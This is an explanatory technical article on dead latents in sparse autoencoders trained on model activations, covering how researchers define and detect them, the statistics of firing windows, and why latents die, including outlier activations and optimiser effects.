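# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders: whether they represent anything, and what they show about a model's features

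## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what would a true feature basis be?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope these directions are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Much of the dictionary can go unused. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. About 65% of the entries never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens (words and word fragments).

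Researchers call such entries dead latents. A dead latent still has as many weights as a working one, and those weights may or may not represent something. It is also unclear whether a dictionary full of dead entries is evidence against the idea that these autoencoders find the features a model really uses. Both questions depend on what it means for a latent to represent something.

### Activations, features and superposition

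As a language model processes a token, each layer passes on a vector of numbers called the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) studies Pythia-70M, among other small open models. Its activation vectors have 512 entries, so each one is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most work with sparse autoencoders assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents a meaningful property of its input, called a feature, as a direction in that space. For example, text about cats would move the activation along one direction and cheerful text along another. Under this hypothesis, the activation is the sum x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present.

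The sum may have more terms than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

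In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.35 from each projection and setting negative results to zero leaves only the right feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, their projections drop to 0.19 each, while the projection for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

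Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for far more directions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses an estimate in which the number of directions that fit into n dimensions at angles of at least φ to one another grows roughly like exp(n·log(1/sin φ)). For 4,096 dimensions and 80°, the leading term alone is about 10²⁷. But the number of features that can be present at once is still limited. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that if at most k of m features are present at a time, and each must be readable by a plain projection, then on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and the number cannot be made much smaller. With non-linear decoding, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

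### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of this kind, one can try to recover the terms. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 hidden units on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons they studied in a one-layer language model. Each hidden unit has an encoder direction eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. Many papers also call these units "features", which is unfortunate because it is disputed whether a unit matches a feature of the model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls the unit a latent, so "feature" can refer to a property that the model represents.

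The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder adds up the result:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The expression inside the brackets is the pre-activation. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a latent fires exactly when its pre-activation is positive. Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

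The squared error keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the activation x. The L1 penalty, scaled by λ, increases with each latent's activation fᵢ, which pushes most latents to zero on most inputs. The penalty also multiplies each fᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues point out that without this factor, training could make every fᵢ small and every dᵢ long, which would lower the penalty while leaving the reconstruction unchanged. In their three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

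As a side effect, the penalty shrinks latent values and sets weak ones to zero. For a single latent with value f and a decoder direction of length 1, and a model activation that extends a distance s along that direction, the loss is (s − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent's value is 0.8 when s = 1 and zero when s = 0.1.

Two other designs, TopK and JumpReLU, select the active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, used values of k between 32 and 128, with a ReLU applied first. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) defines the output as z·H(z − θ), where z is the pre-activation and H is 1 when z is above θ and 0 when it is below, so values above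 the threshold pass through unchanged. The reason a latent is silent therefore differs slightly between designs. A ReLU latent is silent when its pre-activation is not positive. TopK and JumpReLU latents can be silent even when their pre-activations are positive, in TopK because k others are larger and in JumpReLU because the value is below θ.

### Reading, writing, and a latent that never fires

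A latent's encoder direction detects something in the activation, and its decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Superposition gives a reason for the two directions to differ, which Garg and colleagues illustrate with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Cunningham and colleagues expected the directions to be the same, and built their autoencoders with a single set of weights for both.

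Suppose a model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), two directions that overlap. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6. The dot product with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 2, because that vector is at right angles to the happy direction. Similarly, the dot product with (0, 1.25) gives happy's strength of 1, with no contribution from cat. The best detector for a feature therefore tilts away from the other features' directions and need not point along the feature's own.

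In this example, the cosine similarity between detector and direction is 0.8 for both features (1 would mean they coincide). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average close to 0.8 between encoder and decoder directions in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-9B model. The figure fell to about 0.55 in early layers, and in Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values throughout.

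Now build an autoencoder with three latents for this two-dimensional model. Latents 1 and 2 have the two detectors above as encoder directions, the cat and happy directions as decoder directions, and no bias. Latent 3 has (−0.8, −0.6) as both its encoder and its decoder direction, and a bias of −0.5. The pre-activations are:

| What the text contains | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
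|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Happy at strength 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | −1.46 |
| Both | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | −3.06 |
| Latin verse at strength 1, absent from the sample | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.35 | −0.75 | 0.5 |

Latent 3 has a negative pre-activation on any mixture of cat and happy, so it stays silent. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes latents like this in real autoencoders, with negative pre-activations on every input from the start of training. *Beyond a Bag of Features* distinguishes this kind of silence from a milder kind, which latent 2 shows on the cat text in the table. Latent 2 is silent there because its encoder direction is at right angles to the activation, whereas the activation points away from latent 3's encoder direction.

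Because latent 3 outputs zero on every text in the sample, its decoder direction is always multiplied by zero, and replacing it with any other vector would leave the reconstructions unchanged. The model may represent a rare feature, such as Latin verse, along (−0.8, −0.6), and the sample may simply contain no Latin. Or the model may never use that direction, and the numbers are left over from the random values at the start of training. The last row of the table would distinguish these two cases, but only if the Latin feature is strong enough. At strength 0.4 the pre-activation is −0.1, so the latent still outputs zero even though the activation lies along its direction.

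### Three meanings of "encodes"

Saying that a latent encodes a feature may mean that it detects the feature, firing on real inputs when the feature is present and not otherwise. Templeton and colleagues tested only whether the feature is present when the latent fires, which they call specificity. They had another model grade from 0 to 3 how well the text at each firing matched a proposed description. Researchers who generate the activations themselves know the features in advance, so they can use a stricter test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, scores each latent as a yes-or-no classifier for its best-matching feature, counting both misses and false alarms.

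The claim may instead be that the decoder direction matches one the model uses. Nobody has a list of the true directions for a real language model, so researchers compare dictionaries with each other. Peng and colleagues count a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more as a match by default.

Even a live latent can have the right direction for a property and still fail to fire on many inputs that have it. Peng and colleagues followed the property "begins with the letter a" through dictionaries of different sizes, all trained on a Google text-embedding model. They used the matching direction in their largest dictionary as the reference. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent had a decoder direction made up mostly of that reference (a coefficient of 0.91) and fired on 96% of the test cases beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent had nearly the same direction (0.92)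 but fired on only 24% of them. The 2,048-latent dictionary also had a separate latent for "ab", whose direction mixed "ab" with some of "a".

Finally, the claim may be that adding the decoder direction to the model's activations changes its behaviour in a way that fits the feature. Testing this requires a comparison, because adding or removing almost any vector changes the model's behaviour somehow. Liu and Deng picked latents whose decoder weights pointed to a coherent set of tokens, switched them off one at a time, and recorded the change in the model's score for the associated next token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For latents with decoder directions of similar length but no coherent set of tokens, it was between 0.02 and 0.13.

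Switching a latent off subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation. For a dead latent that product is already zero, so switching it off has no effect. An experimenter can only add the direction dᵢ, and must choose and justify the strength.

By definition, a dead latent detects nothing on the inputs researchers have checked, because it never fires on them. It might still fire on other inputs, and its direction might still represent something or affect the model. Sun and colleagues looked at direction separately from firing in their study of latents that fire very often. They tested for information about a token's position by projecting activations onto the decoder direction, whether or not the latent cleared its threshold, because they reasoned that the direction might hold the information either way.

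### One true set of features, or one useful dictionary among several

The claim about a true basis concerns the dictionary as a whole. "Basis" is used loosely here, because in linear algebra a basis has exactly as many vectors as there are dimensions and gives each point one set of coordinates. When a dictionary has more vectors than dimensions, a point has infinitely many sets of coordinates, and only the requirement that few coordinates be non-zero can single one out.

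The strong form of the claim is that the model builds its activations from one particular set of features, and that a good enough autoencoder gives each of them its own latent. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a dictionary with an entry approximately equal to each unknown feature direction in the network. Peng and colleagues have since proved that such a set would be unique under certain conditions. M directions must reproduce every activation exactly, with at most K in use at a time. No two different sparse combinations can give the same activation (the formal condition is somewhat stricter), and the inputs must be varied enough to exercise every combination of K features. Then no alternative dictionary that meets the same uniqueness condition can reproduce the activations with fewer than K terms per input. An alternative with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least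 2K terms, and one with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order.

They use vocabulary as an illustration. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone.

The theorem rules out a dictionary with more than M directions only if that dictionary needs fewer than K terms for every input. It therefore doesn't rule out the true dictionary with an added direction that never fires, because this larger dictionary still reproduces every input with K terms. Dead entries are thus logically compatible with the strong form, and the theorem doesn't constrain where they point.

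The theorem is also conditional, and Peng and colleagues state explicitly that it does not prove such features exist. If two features always occurred together, for instance, no method could separate them from activations alone. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) argues more generally that many different dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction, and that strong structural assumptions are needed to single one out. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it is poorly understood whether real autoencoders satisfy such assumptions. It adds that the usual encoder, a linear step followed by a cut-off, may be too simple to find the solutions for which guarantees exist.

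The weak form is only that the dictionary is a useful description of the activations, and others might serve as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, takes this view and warns against reading a sparse autoencoder as revealing "the" unique feature basis. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features. They judged a dictionary on practical grounds, by whether people can understand when each latent fires and what it does downstream, and whether the latents together account for much of what the layer does.

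On the weak form, the question of whether a dead latent's direction is a true feature has no single answer, because there is no definitive set of features to compare it with. Researchers can still test whether the same direction appears in other dictionaries, whether some untried input activates the latent, and what happens when they add the direction to the model's activations.

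## How do researchers decide that a latent never fires?

Researchers can't run a language model on every possible text, so "never fires" means "did not fire on the inputs they tried". They pick a number of inputs, called the window, and count a latent as dead if it fires on none of them. A common window is 10 million tokens, which Templeton and colleagues used at the end of training. They found that 65% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 34 million, about 35% in one of 4 million, and 2% in one of 1 million.

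### The windows in use

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the same window for their autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They also applied it throughout training, flagging a latent as dead once it had not fired for 10 million tokens and applying an extra loss term to the flagged latents. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses the same threshold for an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model of GPT-4o.

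Other researchers count training steps, so the number of activations a latent must stay silent for depends on the batch size. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tracked latents that stayed silent for 1,000 steps, or about 8.2 million activations in batches of 8,192. Bricken and colleagues used the same batch size but a window of 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations. A window of 1,000 steps would cover 4.1 million activations with the batches of 4,096 that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used for their public suite of autoencoders on Google's Gemma 3 models. It would cover 131 million with the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues mostly used.

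Some papers use inputs other than tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a window of 5 million node embeddings, which are internal vectors of a weather-forecasting model. *SynthSAEBench* counts dead latents over 1 million artificial samples.

A check made during training also differs from one made afterward, because the weights change during the window. Under Bricken and colleagues' rule, a latent that last fired 12,000 steps ago still counts as live. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no latent counts as dead until training has processed 10 million activations, so the number of dead latents starts at zero even if some latents aren't firing.

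The cut-off for a dead latent need not be zero firings. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page with evaluation results for one Gemma Scope autoencoder, lists a "Dead Latent Threshold" of 15. This probably means a latent needs at least 15 firings to count as live.

### What silence says about the firing rate

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, and treat each token as an independent draw. The latent is silent on one token with probability 1 − p, and on n tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to exp(−np), where np is the number of firings one would expect in the window. The chance that a latent looks dead is then:

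| True firing rate | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Once in 1 million | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| Once in 10 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The usual 10-million-token window detects nearly all latents that fire once in a million tokens, but misses about nine out of ten that fire once in 100 million. A latent that fires this rarely would still fire about 1,360 times over the 136 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4o autoencoder in *Persona Features*.

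A higher cut-off changes these numbers a lot. Over 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once in a million has 10 expected firings. It almost never has zero, but it has fewer than 15 about 92% of the time, so the Neuronpedia threshold, if it works as it seems to, would usually label it dead when applied to this window.

The calculation also works backwards. If a latent did not fire in n tokens, how high could its rate be? Setting exp(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Any latent with a rate above 3/n would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of staying silent, and statisticians call 3/n the upper bound at 95% confidence. For the windows above it comes to:

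| Source | Window | Rate that silence rules out |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | 1 million samples | Above once in 330,000 |
| *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* | 5 million node embeddings | Above once in 1.7 million |
| Minegishi and colleagues | 8.2 million activations | Above once in 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues; *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 10 million tokens | Above once in 3.3 million |
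| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million activations | Above once in 34 million |

For running checks these are approximations, since the latent at the end of the window isn't quite the latent at the start.

The bound applies to a single latent chosen before looking at the results. In a large dictionary, some latents will be silent by chance. If a million latents each fired on average once in 3.3 million tokens, about 50,000 of them would still look dead after 10 million. To be 95% sure that no latent above a certain firing rate is among the dead in a dictionary of 34 million, researchers need 34 million × exp(−np) to be at most 0.05, where n is the number of tokens and p is the firing rate. This requires np to be about 20, which weakens the bound from once in 3.3 million tokens to about once in 490,000.

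### Tokens from the same document

The formula assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens in the same document tend to be about the same subject. Suppose a latent that fires on Latin verse does so once per million tokens on average, with 50 firings in every document that contains Latin and none in other documents. A sample of 10 million tokens would then contain an average of 10 firings but only 0.2 documents with Latin. The chance that the latent never fires in the sample is therefore exp(−0.2), or 82%, while the formula gives 0.005%.

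If a latent fires c times in each document where it fires at all, the expected number of chances to observe it falls from np to np/c, and the upper bound on its firing rate rises from 3/n to 3c/n. With c = 50 and 10 million tokens, seeing no firings rules out only rates above about once in 67,000 tokens.

How serious this is depends on how the sample is drawn. Gao and colleagues fed their models contexts of 64 tokens, so a sample of 10 million tokens that uses every token contains about 156,000 contexts. In the worst case, a latent fires on all 64 tokens of a context or on none. If the contexts are independent, the upper bound on its firing rate is then about once in 52,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them all together. A window of 102 million activations from this mixture has two or three tokens per context on average, so the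 simple formula is roughly right.

Repeating data makes the same problem more extreme. Some runs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* cycle through 12,288 distinct activations, for a total of about 33 million presentations. A window of 10 million then contains each activation roughly 800 times. If the weights barely change in that time, the repeats add almost no information, and the bound is 3/12,288, or about once in 4,100 inputs. At the recorded checkpoints, no run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384. For the runs with repeated data, this low count is also weak evidence of how often the latents would fire on fresh text.

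Redundant data may affect training as well as measurement. Bricken and colleagues write that the number of dead latents seems to depend on several factors, including whether training uses too many tokens per context or makes repeated passes over the same data.

### Four kinds of silence in one count

A dead latent may have been silent since its weights were randomly set before training, or it may have fired for a while and then stopped. Gao and colleagues describe latents that stop firing as a growing problem in larger autoencoders. In the runs of Minegishi and colleagues, the number of dead latents increased substantially during training unless they added a loss term aimed at the dead ones. If the count keeps rising after the first full window, some latents that used to fire must have stopped.

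Researchers can tell these two histories apart only by following individual latents across copies of the autoencoder saved at different points in training. Gao and colleagues found that, with their countermeasures, the number of dead latents rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. The total alone isn't enough, because a flat stretch in such a curve could mean either that no latents are changing status or that as many are going silent as are starting to fire again.

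Other latents work but rarely fire. A latent for a little-known village might fire on every mention of it, but the village might not appear in a sample of 10 million tokens. A longer sample of the same kind of text would reveal the latent.

However, a latent that fires rarely isn't necessarily working. *SynthSAEBench* reports that many of its dead latents do fire occasionally, but far too rarely for its window. The benchmark's rarest artificial feature has a base probability of 1 in 2,000 per sample, so a latent that fired whenever that feature was present would fire around 500 times in a million samples. The nearly silent latents therefore don't reliably detect even the rarest feature, and *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training getting stuck in a poor solution.

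Finally, a latent may be silent on the kind of data in the sample but fire on other kinds. Checking for this requires data from a different source rather than a longer sample from the same one. This matters because researchers often train an autoencoder on one kind of text and use it on another. *Persona Features* applies a GPT-4o autoencoder trained on pre-training documents to chat conversations. Sun and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders on one web corpus, OpenWebText, and measured how often the latents fire on another, C4.

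The four cases can overlap. For example, the latent for Latin verse described earlier may not have fired since initialization because it was never trained on Latin, and it may still fire on Latin text.

### The histogram of firing rates

Researchers can also measure how often each latent fires. Bricken and colleagues computed the fraction of tokens on which each latent has a non-zero value, which they call its density, and plotted the densities in a histogram. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because the densities differ by factors of thousands. Latents that never fired can't be plotted on this axis because zero has no logarithm.

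Many of the histograms had two humps, even though dead latents don't appear in them. In one example, the right hump was around one firing in 100,000 tokens and the left around one in 10 million. Bricken and colleagues call the left hump the "ultralow density cluster". By their informal account, almost all the latents in the right hump were interpretable and almost none in the left one were. They suspected that the left hump was an artifact of training the autoencoder and had no counterpart in the language model.

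The usual window is unreliable for latents in the left hump. Of 1,000 latents that each fire on average once in 10 million tokens, about 905 would appear dead in a sample of 1 million tokens, about 368 in a sample of 10 million, and almost certainly none in a sample of 100 million. With 10 million tokens, chance alone determines which of these latents appear dead, and most of the others fire only once or twice.

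Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how long training lasts. Bricken and colleagues found that more of the rarely firing latents in the left hump died when they trained for longer. They concluded that some latents are effectively dead but not counted as dead, and preferred to track the number of latents in the right hump.

One could therefore put the cut-off in the valley between the two humps in the firing rates. In Bricken and colleagues' small experiments, this often separated the two groups perfectly. In runs with many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the humps overlapped, and they needed two more measurements for each latent: its bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. They also kept finding rarer features as they added latents, so in large dictionaries a fixed cut-off by rate alone would eventually discard some rare but real ones. These results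 all come from ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer model, and in other settings the valley may be in a different place or not exist.

### What makes two figures comparable

Researchers who report a percentage of dead latents should at least give the size of the dictionary, the number of inputs in the window, and the number of firings below which a latent counts as dead. If they measure the window in training steps, they should also give the batch size. To interpret the bound on the firing rate, readers also need to know where the text came from, whether it resembles the training data, how many tokens came from each document, and whether any inputs were repeated. Researchers should also state whether the figure comes from a finished autoencoder or a running check during training, and what counts as firing. For a TopK autoencoder, firing normally means being among the k selected latents.

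A table of how many times each latent fired, along with the sample size, would be more useful than any single percentage. Readers could apply their own cut-off, plot a histogram, and see how many dead latents miss the cut-off by only one or two firings.

In the best-known comparison, Gao and colleagues report 7% dead latents in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, while Templeton and colleagues report 65% in one with 34 million. Both used a window of 10 million tokens, so window length can't explain the gap. But the autoencoders also had different activation functions and were trained on activations from different language models, so with the difference in size as well, the percentages alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the training method.

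## Why do some latents never fire?

Latents that stop firing during training die for different reasons from latents that were silent from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists three common causes: starting weights that point into parts of the activation space with few activations, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and other latents that already account for the common patterns. The penalty and the other latents act together, and a single inequality describes both.

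### Pushed below zero during training

The earlier loss calculation showed that an L1 penalty makes a latent's best value zero when s is below λ/2. With many latents, s is the component, along this latent's decoder direction, of whatever the other latents leave unexplained in the activation. While s is below λ/2, gradient descent lowers the latent's value each time it fires.

Early in training, s tends to be small because the decoder direction is random. In 512 dimensions, a vector of length 1 typically extends only about 1/√512, or 0.04, along a random direction. If λ is 0.4, s has to exceed 0.2, so the unexplained part would need a length of about 4.5. The unexplained part also gets shorter as other latents learn the common patterns. The latent survives if training turns its decoder direction toward something useful quickly enough. Otherwise, each firing lowers its pre-activation a little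 more, until it is negative on every input and the gradient stops.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, explains the ultralow-density cluster in this way and describes a second way that training lowers latents' pre-activations. The autoencoders subtracted a bias from each activation before encoding it, which left some weakly active neurons with a nearly constant, non-zero value. If that value is 0.3 and a latent's encoder weight on the neuron is −2, the latent's pre-activation drops by 0.6 on every input, just as if its bias were 0.6 lower. The latent's bias alone therefore understates how far training has lowered its pre-activations.

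*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also treats this kind of death as a failure of optimisation and adds that setting small values to zero outright makes it worse.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou, tests the penalty directly. They trained ReLU autoencoders on a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, starting with no dead latents. With the strongest of four penalties, about 80% of the latents died during training.

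Simon and colleagues write that a high learning rate can kill latents because large steps make them overshoot and collapse to zero. This mechanism is plausible, but their experiment on synthetic data doesn't clearly demonstrate it, because the paper describes the results inconsistently. According to the text, the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, whether or not they had corrected the starting point. According to the caption for the same experiment, less than 6% were dead at every learning rate once they had corrected it.

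The optimiser can also silence a latent that has only just started firing again. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) attributes some deaths to "stale momentum". Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the paper's settings, a new gradient g enters the first average with weight 0.1 and the second with weight 0.001. After a long silence both averages are close to zero, so the first new step is 0.1g/√(0.001g²), or about 3.2 times the learning rate, compared with 1 times the learning rate for a latent with a steady gradient. The running average of the gradient then fades by only 10% per step, so even if the latent does not fire again, its weights keep moving, by about 32 times the learning rate in total. A shift of that size in the wrong direction could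 silence the latent permanently. Wang and colleagues therefore use SparseAdam, a variant that updates a latent's weights and averages only when its gradient is non-zero.

### Permanently negative pre-activations

All of these causes take effect only after training begins, but Simon and colleagues found that in many models most latents are already dead at initialization. They traced this to activations whose average is far from zero.

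Suppose one dimension of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's encoder direction has a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension, that dimension adds about 10 to every pre-activation, and the latent fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the dimension subtracts about 10, and the latent never fires. The content of the input has little effect in either case.

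In general, let w be a latent's encoder direction and μ the average activation. The biases start at zero, so the pre-activation is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The term w · μ is the shift, which is the same for every input. The term w · (x − μ) is the signal, which depends on the input. To compare their sizes, Simon and colleagues define the outlier severity

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the list of standard deviations of the individual dimensions. A large γ means that the shift dominates.

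The share of dead latents then follows in four steps:

1. Each encoder direction starts as a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Its dot product with any fixed vector v is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. Across latents, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d.
2. By the same argument, the signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across inputs.
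3. A latent with a negative shift survives if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one of N inputs. Let C be the number of standard deviations that one input in N is expected to exceed, so that C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d.
4. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shift gives −C‖σ‖/‖μ‖, which is −C/γ. The number of dimensions cancels out.

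The result is

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

For γ = 1, the share is Φ(−4.26), or about 0.001%. For γ = 8 it is Φ(−0.53), or 30%, and for γ = 15 it is Φ(−0.28), or 39%. As γ grows, the share approaches 50%, because only the sign of w · μ matters and half of all random directions point away from the mean.

Checking more inputs only slightly reduces the number of these silent latents. With the usual window of 10 million tokens, C rises to about 5.2, and the silent share for γ = 8 falls only from 30% to 26%. The 3/n rule from the previous section still holds, but most of these latents are so far below zero that no realistic sample would make them fire.

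### Never among the k largest

A latent in a TopK autoencoder must also rank among the k largest of n on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts differ between latents by much more than the signal can change, so nearly the same k latents come out on top every time. The threshold is then roughly the value that only k of the n shifts exceed, which lies t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero. Replacing zero with this threshold in the derivation gives

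P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. This formula also counts latents that never get above zero, since they can't be among the k largest positive values either.

| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% (rough) |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK value for γ = 1 is rough because the argument assumes that the shifts dominate, and Simon and colleagues found a close fit only above γ = 3.

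The formula also predicts more dead latents when k is smaller or the dictionary is larger. At γ = 3 and k = 64, increasing the dictionary from 8,192 to 65,536 latents raises the predicted share of dead latents from 84% to 95%. Trained autoencoders show the same pattern. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, the autoencoders had 2,048 to 16,384 latents and k from 16 to 256. Those with low k took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in larger dictionaries, and some never revived all of them. *SynthSAEBench* reports a rise in dead latents when an average of only 15 fire per input, even with an extra loss to revive them. The rise was largest for Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Neither result shows that the starting shift is the cause, because a small k also means that fewer latents receive a gradient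 on each input.

### How well the formulas fit

Simon and colleagues trained identical TopK autoencoders, with the same auxiliary losses, on different models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The share also varied within ESM3, a protein language model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. γ can differ from layer to layer, so it could explain this variation, while the type of model alone could not.

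They then measured γ and the share of dead latents at initialization for 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put all cases in the same order, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The TopK formula also closely predicts some individual values. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, for example, both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead.

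These correlations depend on how one measures γ. Simon and colleagues first rescale each token's activation to a common length, because the activation's length doesn't affect which latents rank highest on that token. Without this step, large differences in length between activations inflate σ and hide the offset. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation between γ and death was −0.61 when γ was measured without rescaling.

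Synthetic experiments show that a larger γ itself produces more dead latents, at least in artificial data. The correlation across real models can't establish this, because it could reflect some other property that tends to accompany a large γ. Each synthetic sample had 50 dimensions and combined 5 of 100 known feature directions, plus a constant offset in one dimension. Changing only the offset varied γ from about 1 to 50, and the number of dead latents rose with γ every time. Changing σ with a fixed offset gave the same curves, so the effect depends on the ratio of the two. In real models, starting the autoencoder's bias at the centre of the activations cancels the shift, and on AlphaFold3 this lowered the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5%.

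The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents in some layers, particularly in ESM3 and the related model ESM2-650M, where layers with γ between 5 and 15 had 5–15% fewer than expected. The derivation assumes a normally distributed signal, but some activations have heavier tails, meaning more extreme values. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, rather than the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. Replacing C with 8 for a layer with γ = 8 gives Φ(−1), or 16% dead, about half the original prediction. Simon and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an upper bound on how many latents die from ReLU, and as a close estimate only when the tails are near normal.

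### Two routes to recovery

A latent that starts out dead can still start firing during training. Its encoder weights receive no gradient while it isn't firing, so it can start only if other parameters change. Which parameters must change depends on whether its pre-activation is positive.

A latent whose pre-activation is positive but never among the k largest can fire only after the live latents' values fall. At first, the latents that point most strongly along the mean, μ, fire on every input. They quickly learn to reconstruct μ, which takes very large values because their decoder directions have length 1. Once they have captured the mean, their values fall, the threshold for the top k drops, and other latents pass it. On synthetic data with γ = 20, this took about 200,000 training steps. It took about as long when Simon and colleagues froze the bias or added AuxK, an extra loss that trains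 dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

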